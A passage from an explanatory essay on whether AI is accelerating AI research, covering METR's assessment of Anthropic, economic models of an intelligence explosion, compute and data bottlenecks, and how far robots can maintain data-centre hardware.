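### Working back from a doubled pace

In November, Cotra (2026) ran the calculation in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asking how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

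AI capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. Suppose that in a normal year training compute doubles twice and software progress adds another two doublings, for a total of four. To double that to eight while training compute still contributes two, software has to contribute six, three times its usual number. If software normally supplied two-thirds of the growth instead of half, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a range of 2.5 to 3 at this step, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

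Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so with compute fixed, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growing compute made up for this at the old pace, but sustaining a faster pace requires more and more help from AI. Progress has already been faster for some months, so Cotra raises the estimate to a factor of about ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passed outside.

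Each step in the tenfold estimate depends on an assumption that could easily be different, and the starting point matters most. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as the figure for all developers suggests, software progress has to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. That would take only about three times as much labour as before, without allowing for harder ideas, which is close to Kwa's result from the code count.

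The weight on labour matters nearly as much. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast, equal weights imply 6.3 times as much labour. Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 lowers this to 5.3, and a weight of 0.4 raises it to 9.9. Unlike Kwa's method, Cotra's also accounts for bigger training runs, which contribute to progress whether or not AI helps researchers. If Kwa's figure of 1.77 applies only to software, and software supplies half of normal progress, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast.

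The calculation also attributes nearly all of the extra software progress to labour. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that hiring or compute for experiments may also have grown faster, and METR's statement about compute concerned training. If either did, AI accounts for less of the speed-up. Davidson thinks the result counts against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, which is that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. More moderate versions remain possible, including one in which a shortage of compute keeps progress from going more than several times as fast as today.

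Anthropic's staff gave a number similar to Cotra's. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is poor evidence for a tenfold speed-up. METR treated the polls as very loose, and in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options (METR, 2026). People may also answer such a question by thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

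### Other reasons for a steeper line

Even if Anthropic's scores are rising faster, AI may have less to do with it than METR guessed. The faster trend could instead reflect a single large jump, since Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher than earlier models and a straight line drawn through a jump is steeper. If an unusually large training run caused the jump, progress should have continued at its old rate from a higher level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this explanation was reasonable based on released models alone. But the scores of newer internal models kept rising faster than the old trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

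There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph with both and got a slope after Mythos about 1.6 times the old one. On that reading, progress was perhaps 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster doesn't quite rule out a jump because, as dprkay points out, it may refer only to the rate of growth and not to the size of one model.

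In a comment on the assessment, added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more awkward possibility for METR. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of a training method that had helped OpenAI a year earlier. The whole industry's scores on Epoch's public index had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason before answering. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI, and nobody credits coding agents with it, because agents were not good enough at the time.

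This would fit the 1.4 figure well, since other developers' older scores already include OpenAI's faster period. It also fits METR's belief that non-AI factors were important in late 2025. It does not explain why METR, having seen the internal data, thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. METR's reasons are redacted, so an outsider cannot yet rule out either nostalgebraist's reading or METR's on this point.

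Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so the old trend already includes the effect of hiring. Hiring can explain the acceleration only if the company's research staff began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good.

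A developer can raise its benchmark scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, without making the model much better at anything else. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are its own, and its models now pass so much of them that differences between the best models are getting harder to measure. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for similar reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts that nobody knows how far the result applies to more complex work but still considers it significant. METR did not rely on benchmarks alone, though the public has little else to go on. Progress on well-specified tasks is still valuable for AI research, which includes tasks such as speeding up a kernel or repairing a training run.

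Anthropic also had money at stake. Chan and Huamani note that METR did its work while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose progress is accelerating. But Anthropic's public statements were more modest than its private ones, which would not be the case if it were exaggerating its acceleration to sell shares. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

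METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it was not completely independent. It needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could make access harder to get. One team member also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### Anthropic's own threshold

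Anthropic cared whether the figure was above or below two partly because its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The change must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Because the threshold concerns the overall speed-up, staff working three times as fast would not be enough to meet it.

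Outside estimates moved quickly towards the threshold. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but by late September Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

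At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 (the document an American company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without agreeing with METR's estimate that AI already accounted for most of a doubling in pace.

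## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Anthropic's models may now be improving twice as fast as before, but that does not establish whether the pace will keep rising. Better AI could speed up the research that produces the next AI, which would then speed up research further. Or each round of research could yield less than the last, so that progress jumps once and then slows. The outcome depends mostly on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

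### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was a teenager in 1996 when he wrote *Staring into the Singularity*. A blog post by Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening, which asks what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". Computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AIs did the work and ran on the computers they were improving, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described:

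2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. Chip companies kept to a two-year pace only by doing more and more research. The series also assumes that everything else speeds up along with the researchers, but a designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the chip.

### A model in which ideas get harder to find

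Most recent attempts to model the feedback loop add the missing difficulty by borrowing an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI software it can take this form:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed amount of compute. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the rate at which the same team can improve it.

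While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more researchers, because a model that needs half the compute can run as twice as many copies on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles software efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI labour to double the research input again.

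Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The table shows what happens next for three values of r.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

In all three cases the software doubles in efficiency ten times, which makes it about a thousand times as efficient, so an r slightly below 1 would still allow a great deal of progress. The cases would also be hard to tell apart in the early doublings, because the difference between 5.2 and 7.1 months is well within the error of current measurements.

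Yudkowsky's series is the case where λ is 1 and β is 0. In that case, ideas never get harder to find, each doubling of speed doubles the growth rate, and r is infinite.

When r is 1.25, all the doublings together take less than four years, after which the equation gives infinitely good software. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), probably no one in the field expects this to happen. Some factor the equation leaves out would prevent it, but the equation could still describe a large part of the rise before that factor took effect.

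### Estimating r from past research

If software efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

The same division gives an r of about 5 for Thorstad's chip figures. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research grew about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Ideas in chip design got much harder to find over this period, yet r was well above 1, so falling research productivity doesn't by itself show that r is below 1. This figure is weak evidence about software, however, because chips need new factories as well as new ideas.

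Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known estimate for AI software in a March 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how fast research input had grown. They considered a software intelligence explosion plausible, meaning that AI progress could accelerate through software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for r as 1 to 4 and lists other estimates, with central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain the acceleration at about 50%.

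Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the vision and language figures, put little trust in them. They measured research input by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the technique in today's language models that was inspired by work on computer vision. For software progress, they had only an average growth rate, not a year-by-year record. They also note that economists built the model for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years, but that would not necessarily make the wait for experiments a thousand times shorter.

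Their most damaging criticism is that leaving out compute can make r look too high. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. Counting only staff as research input gives an r of about 1.3. But OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total input grew faster than staff did, and r falls to about 0.96.

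In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips would also stop growing, and only labour would increase. With labour contributing a third of the input, r must be divided by three, which gives about 0.3. The same correction reduces the language-model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. On these figures, AI that did all the research would speed it up at first, but growth would then slow.

Davidson makes a similar correction in later work with Thomas Houlden, but gives labour half the weight instead of a third. They also count the ways better software may make each AI researcher more capable or faster, not just cheaper to run, and convert these gains into an equivalent number of extra copies. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many ordinary AI researchers one better AI researcher is worth, and nobody has good data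 on that.

### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden used these figures in 2025 to simulate what would happen after AI had automated all AI research. They assumed that a company replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute stayed fixed. In about 60% of their simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress at recent rates within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten years' worth.

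These percentages depend less on acceleration than they may seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year through software alone requires software progress to be six times as fast, and fitting in ten years requires it to be 20 times as fast. They also assume that the arrival of all those AI researchers would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. That range alone gives about a 60% chance of exceeding six and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The simulations give almost the same results because growth speeds up in some and slows down in others.

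The feedback loop makes more difference to short bursts. In 41% of the simulations, three years of progress took place within four months. With the starting speed-up alone, that would have happened in about 21%.

The starting speed-up is therefore at least as important as r, and just as uncertain. Researchers surveyed about having abundant AI labour gave answers that implied speed-ups of roughly 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements. If so, some of the speed-up is already happening gradually, as at Anthropic.

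### More copies and better models

Tadepalli points out that treating better software as more copies of the same researcher has an odd implication, which is that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a model like this describes an explosion of labour, and that researchers still lack a model of growing intelligence.

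Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of AI research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the company gets huge numbers of AI researchers who have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, so whether it happens depends on the slower one.

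For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the continuous growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year) and gets an r of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's set, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives an equivalent return of 3.45, far above the threshold. Agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, but this doesn't affect the result unless progress on real research is also slower, because the calculation uses only the growth of the time horizon.

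Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. It can still help in deciding what to measure, since knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

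### Compute for experiments

An AI company with a million automated researchers but the same number of chips as before could not test a million ideas at once. Whether this limit would stop an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above one, extra labour can keep research growing even with fixed compute. If it is below one, fixed compute caps the pace of research, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves.

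In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If compute and labour are good substitutes, the companies should have bought much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

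But researchers may need large experiments, because some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. The compute needed for a realistic test grew as the largest models did. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

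The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, which are too few to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because they had a ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two estimates may define research differently, but if the ratio changed over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

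Experiments may slow progress less in a software intelligence explosion than they did in the past. The largest models grew because companies kept adding chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a full-size experiment would stop needing more computing power, so a company could run at least as many as before. Better researchers could also learn more from each experiment by choosing it well, stopping failures early and using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. But if the elasticity is close to zero, these gains would have to continue indefinitely for growth to keep accelerating.

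A ceiling can also be high enough to allow a lot of growth before it is reached. In Tadepalli's model, where human labour is the scarce input, if AI can do 90% of research tasks and no task can make up for another (an elasticity of zero), unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as productive, as in Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times. Both elasticities are below one, so both lead to a bottleneck, but a company would notice the tenfold limit much sooner.

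### The length of training runs

A new model cannot help with research until its training is finished. If training takes three months, a new generation cannot arrive every week, however good the research is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time for each pass through the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Many economic models leave out this delay because improvement in them is continuous.

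A fixed delay still allows very fast growth. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives every three months. The first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second is four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and the fourth sixteen times as good as the third. After one year, AI would be 1,024 times as good as at the start. After two years, if the pattern somehow continued, it would be about 69 billion times as good. This growth outpaces any exponential, though it never becomes infinite. In practice, a long delay matters mainly because it limits how often a company can use what it has learned.

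Companies could use some of their gains in training efficiency to shorten training runs. After ten doublings of efficiency, they could repeat a 90-day run in about two hours, but the resulting model would be no better than the original. If they used half of the doublings for speed and half for quality, the run would take just under three days and have the equivalent of 32 times as much training compute as before. Cutting the training time further would make the model less capable than it could have been. Developers can also improve an existing model without a full training run by giving it better tools, extra practice or more time to think.

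Testing a model, finding its faults and deciding whether to use it also take time. Agents can speed up much of this work, but a company may not want to trust a new model just because its predecessor approved it.

### How much efficiency is left

Software cannot improve forever. No improvement will let an expert-level AI run on a pocket calculator, for example, so the returns to software research must eventually fall. The open question is how much room for improvement will remain when AI takes over the research.

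Davidson and Houlden estimated this by comparing AI with people. They assumed that a human brain performs about 10^24 arithmetic operations over a lifetime of learning, and supposed that training the first fully automated AI researcher might take 10^28, which would make human learning 10^4 times as efficient. Because both numbers are very uncertain, they widened this to between 10^2 and 10^6 times. They then argued that the brain is far from optimal, since it learns from haphazard experience and has to satisfy biological constraints. This added a further factor of between 10^4 and 10^10, for a total of between 10^6 and 10^16.

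The comparison with people shows that large gains are possible, but not that AI researchers could find them. The second factor is much more speculative, because nobody has seen a learner ten billion times as efficient as a human. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Even the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range is far larger than that.

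Progress might slow long before it reached the ceiling. In the simulations, r falls with each doubling of software, and at the median values growth begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten. Some parts of the software have much lower ceilings. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI is best at improving parts like this, there could be a short growth spurt that ends when improving them further makes little difference. Progress would then depend on the parts where AI helps less, until it could improve those too.

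### Research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. If AI lacks it, people may have to keep choosing the experiments, and their time would then limit how fast research moves. Current evidence suggests this is a real limit, since models still overrate their own work and often fail to pick out important findings.

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. An AI can quickly pick everything up to a certain height, but more copies of it cannot reach any higher. A burst of easy improvements might therefore be followed by a long wait for a better AI. In the standard model, by contrast, more researchers always help, and progress follows a smooth curve.

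But AI may be able to learn research taste like any other skill. Good researchers acquire it partly by seeing how thousands of ideas turn out, and an AI company could train a model on the results of all its past experiments.

But the feedback is slow and expensive, because the value of an unusual idea may become clear only after several large training runs. Current models also learn little on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

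### Where software progress comes from

Tadepalli's result depends more on the rate of software progress than on any other input, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collected several. The last column shows the r that each estimate would imply if total research input grew about threefold a year, as they assume in their own calculation.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
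|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The highest estimate comes from February 2026. If it is right, and the gains also apply to running AI researchers, r is well above 1 before any correction for fixed compute. Dividing by three, as Ho and Whitfill do, would still lower r to 0.7.

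The difference between the first two rows may matter more than the overall rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. Some of what looks like software progress may therefore depend on companies adding chips every year. If the number of chips stayed fixed, researchers could keep inventing better methods but have no models large enough to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms improve capabilities only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute, and then stop helping.

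The other uncertainty is how much progress comes from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it does, including from better filtering of text, and Cunningham and colleagues also point to company spending on examples and practice tasks. Developers can probably gain from better filtering only once. Practice tasks are more likely to contribute to an intelligence explosion because AI can already help build them, but the most useful ones still rely on human experts or real files. An earlier study by Ho and others, however, found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage of data less of a problem.

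Research input is also changing faster than the historical estimates allow for. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was probably very small at first, and nobody outside the company knows how large it is now. But if AI labour has become a large input, dividing software progress by staff growth will overstate r.

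### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, which avoids having to predict the effects of full automation. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling a model's effective compute, through more chips or better software, has added about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of the software, so r is 1. For the loop to sustain itself, then, each 4.5-point gain in capability has to double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

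Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI was giving programmers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, staff said that AI had multiplied their productivity by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

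Naam, who found a large gap between METR's benchmark and real work, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. This implies that AI multiplied research productivity by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. Kwa's estimate of the overall speed-up, which allows for the fixed supply of compute, was only slightly higher, at about 1.7. Using Kwa's figure instead of the staff survey, the loop would have to be nearly five times as strong, close to the lower end of Naam's range.

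Naam also argues that AI companies already need exponentially growing resources to maintain their pace, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that AI's most impressive figures translate into much smaller gains in practice. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. This is a good reason not to treat every improvement in AI research as evidence of an explosion.

Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but in an assessment of Anthropic published that November, METR found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. This finding does not refute his main claim, because a one-off doubling is compatible with a weak loop. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

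A loop that cannot sustain itself can still have a large effect. Each gain leads to a smaller one, which leads to a smaller one still. If the loop is 56% as strong as it needs to be, as the staff survey implies, the gains from each outside improvement add up to

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, software progress would eventually settle at 2.3 times its pace without the loop, as long as companies kept adding staff and chips at the same rate. If the loop were only a fifth as strong as necessary, the figure would be 1.25. Growth in the supply of chips could therefore keep AI progress fast even if r is well below 1.

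### Why an AI might trade instead

Long before anyone could measure these quantities, J. Storrs Hall objected in *Self-improving AI* that an AI would usually gain more by doing the work it is best at and trading with others than by trying to improve itself.

A new AI as productive as one good engineer would be competing with the whole computer industry if it tried to redesign all of its own parts. Millions of people already work on better chips, software and power supplies. The AI would do better to specialise, as people do, by taking a job, perhaps designing circuits, and spending its wages on the faster hardware that the industry produces. It would then improve at about the pace of the economy around it, which might itself be speeding up as more AIs joined.

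Hall's argument is strong against the idea of a single machine that improves itself in isolation until it overtakes everybody else, but weaker against a company that can run hundreds of thousands of copies of its model. Such a company has enough AI labour to divide the research among specialists, much as an economy does. It is also already among the best in the world at improving AI, so by Hall's reasoning it should specialise in that. And it cannot simply buy the improvements it needs, because its rivals keep their best methods secret.

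AI companies sell access to their models and use the income to buy chips that they could not make themselves, as Hall recommended. They also keep some compute for research when they could have sold it to customers. According to a post reproduced with Naam's essay, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described AI's ability to do AI research as the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. An investor who expected r to be well below 1 might prefer a company to sell more of that compute. If r is above 1, every month of research that a company gives up for sales could leave it further behind a rival that kept doing the research.

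## Keeping the hardware running and building more of it

Turing called the people who looked after his machine its "servants". Today, far more people build and maintain the hardware for AI than do AI research. If AI research sped up tenfold and hardware work did not, AI companies would have much better programs, but people would still make the chips and repair the computers needed to run them at the same pace as before.

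### What AI needs to run and to grow

A data centre needs constant electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that fans, pumps and chillers have to carry away. Parts also fail one at a time, from power supplies and network cables to AI chips. Technicians replace them, electricians and plumbers maintain the power and cooling equipment, and utility crews keep the grid working.

Building more hardware takes a much longer chain of work than keeping it running. In January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, said that to make more of themselves without people, AI systems would have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build both the buildings that house the chips and the power plants that run them. Separate industries do these jobs now. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI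 chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and both companies depend on many suppliers.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra would like someone to record what people and machines do at every step of the chain, so that researchers could track the number as it falls.

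### When chips fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and that in one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of these stops. That is only about one hardware problem per chip every seven years, but all the chips were working on the same calculation, so one failure could halt it. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

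Software handles the first part of the repair by detecting the fault, taking the affected server out of the job, bringing in a spare and restarting training from the last saved copy of the weights. Meta's staff had to make significant interventions only three times in the 54 days, and the run still spent more than 90% of the time training.

The faulty server still needs attention. An agent can reset it remotely, which may clear the fault. If that fails, a technician has to find the right rack, slide out the server, disconnect its cables and perhaps its cooling pipes, replace the broken part, reconnect everything and test it. Until the server works again, the company has one fewer spare.

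Operators can also avoid repairs by leaving failed servers switched off. Microsoft tried this from 2018 to 2020 with Project Natick, a sealed container of more than 800 servers on the seabed off Scotland. Nobody could touch the servers during that time, and they failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft suspected that the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into equipment both helped. But these were ordinary servers, which run much cooler than racks of AI chips, and their electricity came from the shore.

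### What robots can do now

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Google and the robot maker Apptronik tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands.

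The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not say how many attempts it counted, how long each one took or how fast the line was moving. If 96% is the success rate per bracket and the robot picked one a minute, somebody would have to deal with about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift.

Work with the fingers is much less reliable. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the company's figures for the previous model, which succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 46%. The bulb result is a bad sign for repair work, which requires fitting the new part as well as removing the failed one. For the newer model, Google reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even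 if the new model doubled the 36%, it would still fail to screw in the bulb in 28% of attempts.

General language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten household and industrial tasks on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The test resembles maintenance in that a technician also learns a procedure on one rack and applies it to a slightly different one. But a simulation leaves out most of what makes real repairs awkward, such as worn screws and stiff cables.

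In another simulated test, in October, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging where things were, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four lost to a specialised model at jobs like opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too badly to lift it, then succeeded when told to hold the handles. Without a record of its earlier actions, a model could pick up a block but repeated the same failed attempt to put it in a box.

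Robots have improved very quickly since late summer. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August, then to 43% by November. On Playground's overall index, the leader's relative capability rose more than ninefold in those last three months. This gain is smaller than it sounds because the index is based on odds, and a ninefold rise in the odds takes a system from winning half its comparisons with a rival to winning 90%. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

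Language models now hold the top two places on that index. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether humanoids are held back more by bad bodies or bad brains. These results favour Cotra, who blames the brains, because scores rose ninefold between August and November and robot hands did not improve that much. Lee is still right that the human hand has far more touch sensors than any robot's. This matters most for jobs where a camera can't see what the fingers are doing, such as pushing a connector into the back of a server.

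### From a test to an unsupervised repair

If replacing a part takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it would finish the whole job without a mistake only 66% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it would succeed 99% of the time. Some mistakes are easy to recover from, such as dropping a bracket, but others do damage that needs its own repair, such as tearing a network cable.

A data centre is an easier place for a robot to work than a kitchen. It is indoors and well lit, and it holds thousands of nearly identical machines. Its owner could also redesign the servers so that a simple arm can pull them out. Inspection is easier still, because a robot only has to walk past the racks and look. Companies already sell four-legged robots for inspection and security work, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600 (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*).

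Lee expects roughly this arrangement across industry. A cheap robot bolted to the floor would do 95% to 99% of a job, and a person would bring it parts and fix it when it breaks. That would cut labour costs a great deal but still require a person on site.

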